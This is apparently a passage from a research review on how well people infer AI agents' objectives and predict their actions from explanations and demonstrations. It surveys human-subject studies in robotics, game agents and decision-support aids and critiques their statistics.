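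People understood the reward function less well and reported more workload when it had more features. Stating the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of it increased workload. Abstraction, which merges several features into one, was the next most effective approach. When there were many features, it was also associated with lower workload and better ratings. Sanneman and Shah's classification of techniques includes both showing behaviour and describing objectives, so this ranking favours stating objectives over showing behaviour. However, some people may have copied the weights into the tests.

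The experiments collected in Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents carried them out. She concludes that complete information increases people's workload, and that abstractions can balance completeness and workload only if they suit the domain and the user. The scout's commander, who must judge several routes while she reads, might be better off with "this scout puts speed before everything else" than with a list of twelve weights.

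A later experiment shows what makes an abstraction suitable. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated abstractions automatically by looking for the groupings that maximise

I(Y; Z) − λ · I(X; Z)

Here X is the detailed description, Y is the reward and Z is the abstraction. The first term is how much the abstraction reveals about the reward, the second is how much detail it retains, and λ sets how heavily detail is penalized. Suppose four squares on a map have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1. A map that merges the two good squares into one region and the two bad ones into another has regional averages of 0.9 and −0.8. The reader needs to remember one distinction instead of four numbers, and the mean squared error in the rewards is only 0.025. Merging the best square with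 the worst and the middle two with each other gives an equally simple map, but its error of 0.745 is too large for the map to be useful.

Participants saw such maps as coloured grids of 25 squares. They ranked the importance of different features and drew the best path they could from a start to a goal. Sanneman and colleagues analysed answers from 45 people, who each worked with two grids. On one, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and on the other the rewards were random. Maps with larger errors led to worse rankings, with correlations of −0.97 on the steady grid and −0.83 on the random one. They also led to worse paths, though the correlations were weaker (−0.63 and −0.68). More detailed maps increased workload significantly only on the random grid.

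With a correlation as strong as −0.97, people were probably reading the ranking off the map, so maps with larger errors gave them worse rankings. The paths are a better test because people had to plan them. In a second experiment, the reward depended on colours instead of locations, and the abstractions were harder to display. More accurate abstractions again improved people's rankings but did not significantly improve their paths. This fits Sanneman and Shah's earlier worry that people may know a robot's objectives and still be unable to predict its behaviour.

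### Choosing what to show

If it is hard for people to plan from stated weights, watching the robot has an advantage, because the robot has already done the planning. But most behaviour reveals little about the weights behind it, which is the identifiability problem in practice. Huang and colleagues therefore had a simulated self-driving car choose the situations in which people would watch it. The car taught people only through this choice of examples, and it always drove as its weights favoured.

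The method needs a model of the learner, which starts with many candidate sets of weights, all equally likely. The method searches 21,216 traffic situations, each with three lanes and one other car. For each situation, it calculates how the car would drive and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability the modelled learner would then assign to the true weights. It adds the situation that raises this probability most to the lesson and repeats the search, stopping after ten examples or when no further example would help.

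The results depend heavily on the model of the learner. A perfect learner rules out any weights that would have produced even a slightly different trajectory, so the method shows that learner a single example. People can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues tried five models of less exact learners. Some of these learners rule out weights only if the trajectory would have looked clearly different, while others only judge such weights less likely.

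Participants watched the examples chosen for a lesson and then faced six new situations. For each, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong. The main experiment kept 161 of 191 participants after an attention check. The best lesson was designed for people who rule out weights whose trajectories look clearly different from those shown, and it beat the lesson designed for a perfect learner (P = 0.025). Since it was the best of five, that difference would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The best lesson also did not significantly beat eight situations picked at random (P = 0.23), even though most of those showed the car driving without interacting with the other vehicle.

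People did well on a type of situation if they had seen the car make the right manoeuvre in a similar one. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen nothing of that type. The method assumed that participants would learn the trade-off behind the car's choices, but those who watched it cut in front of another vehicle tended to expect it always to cut in, even though it would have braked and merged behind if the gap had been smaller.

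Huang and colleagues then added examples until the lesson included both manoeuvres in each type of situation. With new participants, this version did better than the random situations (P = 0.049), while random examples that covered all the manoeuvres did not (P = 0.159). The evidence is borderline, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. Even so, showing people the robot's behaviour on both sides of a trade-off is a sensible way to teach them where the trade-off lies.

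### Choosing what the learner would not expect

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) choose each demonstration by how much it would surprise the learner. In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud. It first takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, so the learner can work out that the penalty for mud is at least two steps' worth of points, but not how much larger it might be. On a second map, two patches of mud block the way and the detour takes four extra steps. The learner may well expect another detour, but the robot walks straight through one of the patches. Now she also knows that the penalty is at most four steps' worth, so it lies between two and four.

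In general, the robot's behaviour shows that its true weights w satisfy

w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

where μ_robot lists the totals that the robot's route collects for each feature and μ_expected lists those of the route the learner had expected. The method samples weights that she might still believe in and works out which route each set would lead her to expect. It then shows the demonstration that rules out most of her remaining possibilities, updates its model of her and repeats the process. The older method that Lee and colleagues used for comparison changes one action in the robot's route and then lets the robot act optimally again. This can produce alternatives that nobody would think of, such as a robot that avoids mud at first and wades through it a moment later.

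The researchers recruited 216 people, later excluding four as outliers, and taught them about robots in three simple worlds. Participants knew each world's three features but had to infer the weights from five to seven demonstrations. They then predicted the robot's route on six new maps per world. Two maps were easy because most of the weights a learner might plausibly hold would lead to the right route, and two were hard because few would. Half of the participants also received lessons that introduced the features gradually. In theory, all four sets of demonstrations narrowed the weights equally by the end.

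| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Correct on easy maps | Correct on hard maps | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed action | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One changed action | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| What the learner would expect | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| What the learner would expect | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Lee and colleagues report that demonstrations chosen to surprise the learner made people worse on easy maps (83% correct, compared with 90%) and better on hard ones (44%, compared with 37%). The improvement on hard maps was barely significant (P = 0.048), and the overall difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. Participants also rated lessons with the surprising demonstrations as more demanding.

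All the losses on easy maps came from one of the four groups, which received surprising demonstrations without a gradual introduction to the features. The group that received both did as well as any other on easy maps and scored highest on hard ones. This suggests that a robot may need to make sure people know which feature to look at before it shows them something unexpected. A new experiment is needed to confirm this, because the comparison came after the main analysis and gradual introductions had no significant effect on their own.

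The hard maps test whether people know the weights precisely enough to predict a close decision. Even after the best lesson, people got more than half of these maps wrong, although the worlds had only three features and people knew all three beforehand. Telling them that mud counts as three steps would have given them the exact ratio, but they would still have had to plan the route.

### When people need the objective named

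Well-chosen behaviour can convey much of what an explanation would when a person already knows which few objectives are involved and mainly wants to predict what the robot will do in similar situations. The robot must also be able to choose what she sees, so that she watches it take a detour in one case and refuse one in another. For a passenger in a car, traffic determines which decisions she sees and when, so she might ride for weeks without seeing the manoeuvre that would correct her impression.

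People need the objective named when the behaviour has several possible explanations and they have to act on the right one. A path close to the laptop might mean the robot gives too little weight to keeping its distance, or that it is trying to keep the mug level on a difficult turn. The participants in Merker and colleagues' study knew all the objectives and still often picked the wrong one. Someone who didn't know the robot considered the laptop would be even less likely to pick the right one.

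Behaviour is also a poor way to communicate uncertainty. A robot that is confident the laptop doesn't matter and one that has no idea whether it matters may carry the mug along the same path. However carefully the second robot chooses its path, a person can't learn from the path alone that a demonstration involving the laptop would be useful. She can learn this if the robot asks about the laptop.

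But she can't tell from a name alone which way the robot is wrong or by how much, and a demonstration helps with this. One participant who preferred rollouts said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from nothing. A robot could say that it is unsure about the laptop and then show how close it would currently pass. This would probably have prevented some of the confusion about what "distance" meant. Merker and colleagues suggest something similar for future work. There is also some evidence for combining the two when the aim is to teach the whole value function. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better if demonstrations accompany its numerical reward function.

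## Experiments on predicting an agent's next action

A person who only has to fit her work around a robot's may not need to know its weights if she can predict what it will do next. In the experiments below, people watch an agent, with or without an explanation, and then say or show what they expect it to do. The designs differ mainly in whether the explanation covers the situation people have to predict or they have to apply what they learned to a new situation or partner.

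### Predicting, reading and predicting again

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated medic and engineer who work through a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic rescues them. Under a "search" policy, they explore every room before clearing rubble or rescuing victims. Under a "rescue" policy, they deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Under a "fixed" policy, they walk a set route and ignore both. One move can fit two policies. For example, an engineer going east may be heading for an unexplored room or a pile of rubble, and its next move depends on which.

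The method explains a move using only a record of what the agent saw and did. It first copies the policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the rooms that ends in an action. It then takes the branch that led to the move. If that branch only checks which rooms are unexplored, even though rubble is in sight, the agent is probably exploring. Finally, a language model turns the branch into a few sentences, for example that the engineer is moving south to get closer to a room with rubble.

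The trees chose the same action as the search and rescue policies between 83% and 96% of the time, and the system gives an explanation only when the tree's action matches the policy's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations still may not be faithful, because a tree and a policy could choose the same action for different reasons.

Twenty-nine participants, mostly college students, watched an animation of an agent without knowing its policy and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that looked false, and predicted again. Some explanations came from the method and some from a human expert. Others came from a language model that had seen raw samples of the agent's observations and actions instead of the branch. The rest listed the conditions on the branch.

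People predicted significantly better with the method's explanations than with no explanation, the raw-sample explanations or the lists. The paper reports these advantages as three odds ratios, but its main text and appendix pair them with different baselines. An odds ratio of 4 would raise someone's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and one of 14 would raise it to 93%.

| Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval | Baseline in the main text | Baseline in the appendix |
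|---|---|---|---|
| 14.15 | 6 to 33 | Raw-sample explanation | No explanation |
| 18.14 | 5 to 61 | List of conditions | Raw-sample explanation |
| 4.01 | 1.5 to 11 | No explanation | List of conditions |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made an unaided prediction before every explanation, so that baseline has the most data and should give the most precise estimate. The ratio with the smallest standard error, 14.15, is therefore probably the comparison with unaided predictions. The main text's version would also mean that people predicted much worse after reading the lists or the raw-sample explanations than after reading nothing, which is possible but would be striking. All three ratios are significant in either version, so only the sizes of the advantages are in doubt.

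The comparison with no explanation has a weakness, because people made their second prediction after a second look at the same case. The second look can't account for the whole gain, though, since people who read raw-sample explanations also had one and did much worse. In the comparison with lists, the list and the method's explanation draw on the same conditions. One branch printed in the paper has 32 of them, mostly that some room has no rubble or that an agent is somewhere else. The language model picks out the few that matter and adds a guess about the agent's goal. People benefited from this summary, but it's unclear from the study how much was due to the shorter text and how much to the stated goal.

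Zhang and colleagues also report that their explanations were on a par with the expert's because the difference in accuracy was not significant (P = 0.455), but this is weak evidence of equality. The test uses only the 16 pairs in which a participant was right with one explanation and wrong with the other. The P-value implies that these pairs split 10 to 6, and significance would have required a split of at least 13 to 3. Participants clearly preferred the expert's explanations. They did not significantly prefer the method's explanations to the raw-sample ones, although they predicted far better with the method's. In interviews, some participants admitted that a raw-sample explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent.

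### Errors that readers did not catch

Some explanations contained false statements, but participants were not significantly more likely to mark an error when an explanation contained one (odds ratio 1.62, 95% interval about 0.3 to 10, P = 0.609). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors. The estimate is too imprecise to be sure of that, but designers shouldn't count on users to catch mistakes.

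The errors also had no significant effect on prediction accuracy. An explanation can get a detail wrong, such as the contents of a room the agent will only pass through, and still give the right destination. In one of four comparisons, between the method's explanations and the expert's, people predicted less accurately when they believed they had found errors (odds ratio 0.18, P < 0.001). Perhaps readers who distrusted an explanation relied on their own guess instead.

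A false reason is harder to catch than a false fact. The study's tutorial includes an explanation that a medic is going to a room to rescue a victim, but the medic then walks past the victim. Participants in the prediction task could not yet see what the agent did next, so the tutorial told them to look only for false facts. A commander is in the same position when she has to plan around a scout's move before it happens.

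### Does the explanation reach the next decision?

An explanation of an agent's current move helps predict its next one only if both moves serve the same goal. For example, an explanation that the engineer wants to remove a pile of rubble doesn't indicate where it will go once the rubble is gone. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, predict agents' next actions from explanations it had written, with 20 cases per condition. Using explanations written from the tree, GPT-4 was right about rescue agents 80% of the time when they were still on their way to a goal, but only 40% of the time when the current move would complete the goal. In the latter cases, it was right 65% of the time using explanations it had written with no information about the policy.

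In the same tests, the type of explanation mattered most when GPT-4's default assumption was wrong. In cases that fitted both searching and rescuing, GPT-4 assumed the agent was rescuing unless the explanation indicated otherwise. For search agents, it predicted the next action correctly 90% of the time with explanations from the tree, 5% with those from raw samples, and 30% with those written without information about the policy. For rescue agents, where the assumption was correct, its accuracy was at least 80% with all three types.

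For the fixed policy, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action more accurately when it identified the agent's strategy less often. Its explanations from the tree correctly identified the strategy in 80% of cases, but it then predicted the next action only 40% of the time. With raw samples, it identified the strategy in 5% of cases and predicted the action in 65%, because it noticed that the agent kept moving north and south. These results are for a language model, and people might have performed differently.

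One remedy is to include in the explanation a later action that the current one makes possible. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about agents playing StarCraft II, a strategy game. They often referred to a future action that depended on the current one, and the paper's method generates explanations that do the same. An ordinary causal explanation of why the agent trains soldiers is that it does so to have a larger army and destroy more of the enemy. A "distal" explanation adds that training them enables the agent to attack.

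Ninety people then watched agents in three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation for each, and answered questions about four new videos per scenario.

| Scenario | Action to name | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | The agent's next | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | The agent's next | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | The participant's own | 46% | 50% | 81% |

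In every scenario, people did significantly better with distal explanations, which name a later action the agent is preparing for, than with no explanation. Distal explanations were significantly better than causal ones only in the building scenario, where the question was "What would you do next?" The largest gain was therefore in choosing an action that supports the agent, and the evidence that naming the later action helps people predict the agent itself is much weaker. The building result is still encouraging for collaboration, since a partner who knows which step the agent is preparing for can help prepare for it. A practical drawback is that the researchers had to draw a causal graph for each scenario by hand.

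### Better predictions without more trust

In the studies so far, people needed some idea of the agent's goal. In *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019), everyone knew the goal, which was for a robot arm to open a medicine bottle. Some of these bottles have caps that one must push or pinch while twisting. A push is hard to see on video, so an observer can miss this necessary step.

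The 150 participants, in five groups, watched the robot succeed once and fail once with the same bottle. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw a symbolic panel, which displayed the robot's planning in real time as a sequence of actions such as grasp, push and twist. The third saw the videos with a haptic panel, which showed the forces on the gripper, and the fourth saw both panels. After each video, the fifth group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

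Participants then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle on a scale from 0 to 100. Finally, they watched the robot make a new attempt to open the same bottle, without panels or text, and predicted each next action from eight options. The averages appear in *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019).

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
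|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Symbolic panel | 81.9 | 64% |
| Haptic panel | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

The symbolic panel significantly raised both trust and prediction accuracy, with or without the haptic panel beside it. The haptic panel alone raised neither. The text summary improved predictions (P = 0.036) but not trust, and its readers did not predict significantly worse than people who had seen the symbolic panel. The evidence that the text improved predictions is weak, since the result would not remain significant after correcting for the comparison of four groups with the baseline. With that correction, the symbolic panel's two accuracy results would remain significant, but its two trust results would not.

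Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Prediction and trust are better treated separately, since someone who can predict that a robot will fail to open a bottle has good reason to trust it less. Because every group had seen one success and one failure, the 10 or so extra points of trust came from the panel, not from better performance by the robot. The researchers suggest that seeing each planned step makes the robot look like a rational decision-maker. That impression might be correct, but participants had no additional evidence that the robot could open bottles.

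The gains in prediction do not show that anyone learned about the robot's objectives. The symbolic panel showed which action tends to follow which, so it was more like a series of proposals than a set of reasons. People could later use this sequence without the panel, at least for the same bottle and soon afterwards. They could also learn much of it by watching. After two videos, the group without explanations was right 48% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

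### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

The experiment by Anderson and colleagues, described earlier, is a harder test of whether people can apply what they learned to new situations, because the map kept changing and people predicted each attack before seeing the explanation for it.

The agent estimates the future reward of each attack separately for six types of outcome, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a friendly one. It then adds them up and chooses the attack with the highest total:

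Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the attack, and the sum runs over the types of outcome c. The sum gives expected future reward, not the weights behind it. The reward bars show each Q_c for each possible attack, so a viewer can see which gains outweighed which losses. The attention maps, usually called saliency maps, show how much the estimates change when one property of an object changes, such as its health or whether it is a friend. Objects with a larger effect on the estimates appear brighter.

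The bars revealed a flaw in the agent that was hard to see from its behaviour. While learning, the agent had made some attacks at random, and a few had hit its own side. It continued to predict penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy, although it no longer attacked friends when it had a choice. Eight participants noticed that it overpredicted these penalties, and all eight had seen the bars. Someone responsible for correcting the agent would want to know about this flaw, even though it might never help them predict a move.

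No group's predictions got better over the 14 decisions. People struggled when the agent did something that struck them as odd. At the fourth decision, 77% were wrong. Many expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or was threatening a friend, but it attacked elsewhere for more points. Most people who got this right had seen the bars. At the tenth, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, partly to preserve its own health. Everyone who had seen only the bars got this wrong, but some who had also seen the attention maps got it right because the maps had shown that the agent looked at its own health.

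People with neither explanation did best at the three decision points where people with both did worst. At one of these points, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the status of friends and enemies, and the health of each enemy, and chose the wrong quadrant. In simple cases, people can predict better with a simple rule than with a fuller explanation, particularly if they have only a few minutes to apply the explanation.

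Each of these observations concerns a single decision and groups of about 30 people, and the researchers looked for the patterns after seeing the results, so the observations are better treated as hypotheses than as findings. A new experiment could test them by choosing in advance some situations where the obvious guess is right and some where it is wrong. It could also let half of the participants ask for an explanation only when they want one. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, which would spare people from reading them in easy cases.

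### Coordinating now and understanding later

Knowing what a partner will do next is most valuable when there are several good ways to share a task and both partners must choose the same one. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this with two computer games in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In one, a person and a robot in a maze must each collect a jewel from behind a door that opens only while the other stands on a button. They can do this in different orders. In the other game, a person and two robots must cross a space to different goals without colliding.

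Before a game, the robot presented one strategy to three groups of participants. The first group saw a few key moments as captioned images, the second saw a video of the whole strategy, and the third saw a video that paused at the key moments to show the captions. A fourth group saw nothing. A typical caption describes one player moving to the upper button while the other collects the upper jewel. The researchers call these images and videos strategy explanations, although none of them gives reasons for the strategy. In this report's terms, the captions are proposals for both partners and the videos are demonstrations.

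In the maze, people who had seen the key moments, as images or in a video, finished the first game significantly faster than people who had seen nothing. The plain video did not help significantly in the maze, but all three formats did in the crossing game. Pandya and colleagues suggest that format matters less in the crossing game because players only have to avoid one another, whereas in the maze each depends on the other's help.

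The groups were small, though, with 7 to 14 people each and 43 people with usable data in total. The researchers also removed outliers from each measure. The degrees of freedom suggest that this left 34 people in the comparison of first crossing games, about a fifth fewer.

Finishing faster does not prove that people predicted the robot better, and they were never asked to predict anything. The captions also revealed a way to solve the maze, which people who were shown nothing had to find themselves. The maze robot also inferred each person's strategy from her first moves and adopted it, so a person could do well without following the robot's plan.

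In the last part of the study, after games covering the different strategies, participants played with a new robot that followed a random strategy without announcing it, to test whether anything carried over. The groups no longer differed significantly in how long they took (P = 0.79 in the maze and 0.29 in the crossing game). Pandya and colleagues attribute this to practice, because everyone had already played several times from the same starting position.

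Practice is a plausible reason for the result. People who had seen no strategies tended to repeat whichever one they had used first, while people who had seen them tried significantly more. If a wide repertoire helps with an unpredictable partner, the second group should have had an advantage. Either the games were too easy for a wide repertoire to matter or the groups were too small to reveal its benefit. An undetected benefit is most plausible in the crossing game, where group membership accounted for 11% of the variation in time, compared with 3% in the maze.

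A proposal such as "you take the upper button and I'll take the jewel" can settle who does what in one game without teaching a person how the robot chooses between strategies. The person could anticipate a new robot's actions only by learning something the two robots had in common, and a robot that picks its strategy at random offers few such similarities. A fairer test of transfer would use a second robot with the same priorities as the first in a maze with a new layout. Some participants would hear why the first robot preferred one strategy to another, and all of them would predict the second robot's first move before seeing it.

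## Decision-support experiments that separate advice from reasons

A decision aid's recommendation is a proposal about what the person using it should do, such as which treatment to prescribe. The aid takes no action itself, unlike a robot that announces a strategy and then carries out its part. Since the person doesn't have to anticipate the aid's behaviour, researchers seldom ask what she thinks it is trying to achieve. They measure how accurately people decide with the aid, how well they decide later without it, and how selectively they follow it. Researchers call following a wrong recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

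None of these measures tests whether people can infer a system's values, but the experiments are still useful because in some of them people saw the reasons without the recommendation, which never happened in the scouting game.

### Reasons without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, some people had help with the second, and the third tested what they had learned.

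Every participant worked under three conditions, with different facts in each. In one, they found out only whether their answer to the second question was right. In another, they also read the relevant fact after answering. In the third, a simulated AI assistant helped them, and the kind of help differed between experiments. In the first experiment, the assistant showed a recommendation and the fact before people answered. In the second experiment, people answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third experiment, the assistant showed only the fact, before people answered.

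The researchers scored people by how far they had improved since the first question:

change = (later − first) / (1 − first) if the later score is higher

change = (later − first) / first if it is lower

| What the assistant showed | Immediate change with assistant | Immediate change without help | Learning with assistant | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from the fact as feedback |
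|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Both, after the person's own answer (268) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Fact only (221) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate answers. Only the fact without a recommendation taught them significantly more than hearing "right" or "wrong" (P = 0.0007), and a replication with about 300 people confirmed this. The explanations contained enough information to learn from in every experiment, since people learned a good deal from the same facts when they received them as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people process a reason more carefully when they need it to reach an answer. They inferred this from how much people learned and didn't measure attention directly.

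The improvement without help is probably partly an artefact of the formula. Each person's score in a condition is usually based on only two or three facts. With two facts, someone who goes from one right answer to two gains 1, but someone who goes from two to one loses only 0.5. For people who are usually right, random changes therefore average above zero, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores.

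The comparison between kinds of help is less secure than the comparisons within each experiment, because the researchers never randomly assigned people to a kind of help. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, although the replication used only volunteers. Green arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. No group saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiments can't show what the explanation added to the advice. They also can't show whether people who see only explanations are better at catching mistakes, because the assistant was always right.

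People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the fact alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26), but both groups learned about nutrition. Someone who now knows that avocados are fatty can predict how an accurate assistant will answer the next question about avocados, but not how it would trade one goal against another, because the quiz had no such trade-offs.

### The argument against recommending

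In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that for many decisions, AI systems should stop giving recommendations by default. He imagines two friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When he described them in a talk, all but three of more than a hundred people said they would prefer Prudence.

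Miller's argument is partly about control, because a person who receives a recommendation doesn't choose which option the system discusses. It is also about how people reason, which tends to involve coming up with a few hypotheses and looking for evidence for or against each one. A recommendation encourages them to fixate on one hypothesis, and the accompanying explanation usually gives only the evidence for that hypothesis. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The most successful trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

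Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system may rule out unlikely options but lets the person choose which of the others to examine. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven conditions to three, and the doctor can ask for the evidence for and against any of them. He recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options will probably take more mental effort.

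With an ordinary explanation, the doctor asks why the AI gave its diagnosis, while under his proposal, evaluative AI, she asks what is causing the patient's symptoms. The second question is the right one for someone who will make the decision herself, but the scouts' commander also has to know what her scouts favour, because they will carry out the next plan.

### A test with house prices

Miller and others tested the idea in an experiment on house prices. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. The system's explanations showed how strongly each feature x supported a price h, using a measure called weight of evidence:

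woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20% of the others. Good construction then adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score for a high price. If 30% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others have a fireplace, a fireplace subtracts about 0.29. The system sums these numbers, as the scouts' planner sums its weighted goals. But these weights measure how well each clue predicts a price, so a person who learned them all would know how the model estimates prices but not what its objectives are.

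The first group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence but not which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price | Evidence for every price |
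|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw the evidence for every price followed the model much more selectively. They agreed with it over 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with less than 10 points in each of the other groups. They also had a significantly better Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in her answer and the result, counted as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong, so lower scores are better. But the average score in every group was worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by giving every answer a confidence of 50%. The houses were hard to judge, and people were generally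 too confident in their answers.

The second group's results look very different from those of the nutrition quiz, where people did well with only an explanation. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" makes sense on its own, but "The age of this house is strong evidence" makes sense only if the reader knows what it is evidence for. Le and colleagues explain the difference similarly. When they asked 95 other people to explain their answers in writing, those who saw evidence for an unnamed price often ignored it and judged from the house's features.

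The results support part of Miller's argument. Over-reliance was about 20 points lower without a recommendation, and people took no longer to decide. But over-reliance was just as low in the second group, so withholding the recommendation seems to have been enough to reduce it. Seeing evidence for every price did help people reject fewer correct predictions than the second group did (24% against 41%), though they still rejected more than those who saw a recommendation (18%).

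The experiment can't show that people with evidence for every option are better off without a recommendation, because no group received both that evidence and a recommendation. Comparing the three prices may have helped people, rather than the lack of a recommendation. There was also no group without AI support, so some of the agreement with wrong predictions may reflect mistakes people would have made anyway. With only three possible prices, people hardly had to come up with their own hypotheses, which is central to Miller's account.

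Evidence about every option can also mislead people if it all comes from the same faulty model. For one house, the model gave only favourable evidence about a medium price and strong evidence against a high price. The right answer was high, but all the participants who had evidence about every price chose medium.

### How advice and reasons affect a decision

None of these experiments had a group that saw only a recommendation. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) included such a group. People used six facts about a patient to predict whether the patient had diabetes. One group had no help, a second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a third made a prediction before seeing the recommendation, and a fourth saw only which two facts had influenced the AI most. The analysis covered 202 people, and the AI was 87% accurate.

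Li and colleagues model an unaided person as giving each fact a weight, w. Advice changes the weights:

w → w ± cδ

Here c is the AI's confidence, δ is how much the person responds to advice, and the sign depends on whether the AI predicts diabetes. Advice therefore pushes her towards or away from a particular answer, depending on whether she trusts the AI. In the model, an explanation only makes her focus more on the highlighted facts and less on the others, without changing her weights.

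The evidence for the first half of this account is stronger. With immediate advice, the model predicted people's decisions correctly 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best standard method. With explanations alone, it was correct 72% of the time, slightly less often than a simple logistic regression. The paper compares methods of predicting people's decisions, not how accurate those decisions were in each group, so it doesn't show whether advice or explanations helped people more.

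### Explaining the difference from the user's likely choice

Gajos and Mamykina found no learning when a recommendation came with its reasons, but people may learn from a different kind of reason. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. The right answer depended on a weighted sum of how well each exercise suited the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers estimated the weights from an expert's rankings, and estimated a second set from untrained people's choices to predict what a typical participant would choose.

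An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. A contrastive one named the exercise that many people would choose and explained why the AI's choice was better. For example, the AI suggested pilates for Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The explanation conceded that resistance training, the popular choice, may build more muscle, but argued that pilates does more for flexibility. This is an explanation that names a trade-off, like the full explanations in the scouting game. To find the trade-off, the program subtracts one exercise's weighted features from the other's:

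difference = w ∘ g(AI's choice) − w ∘ g(likely human choice)

Here g lists how well the exercise fits the character on each feature, and ∘ means multiplying feature by feature. Positive entries are advantages of the AI's choice and negative ones are drawbacks. The language model GPT-4 then turned the result into sentences.

The 628 participants answered 5 questions alone, 14 under their group's condition, and then another 5 alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

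| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after she made it | 43% | 59% |

People who read explanations contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human choice did about as well with the AI's help as those who read ordinary explanations, and significantly better once that help ended (P = 0.02). So people can learn from a recommendation that comes with reasons, and designers who want them to learn need not withhold the recommendation, as Miller proposes doing. But contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people in the groups with AI support chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for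 unaided people on the same questions.

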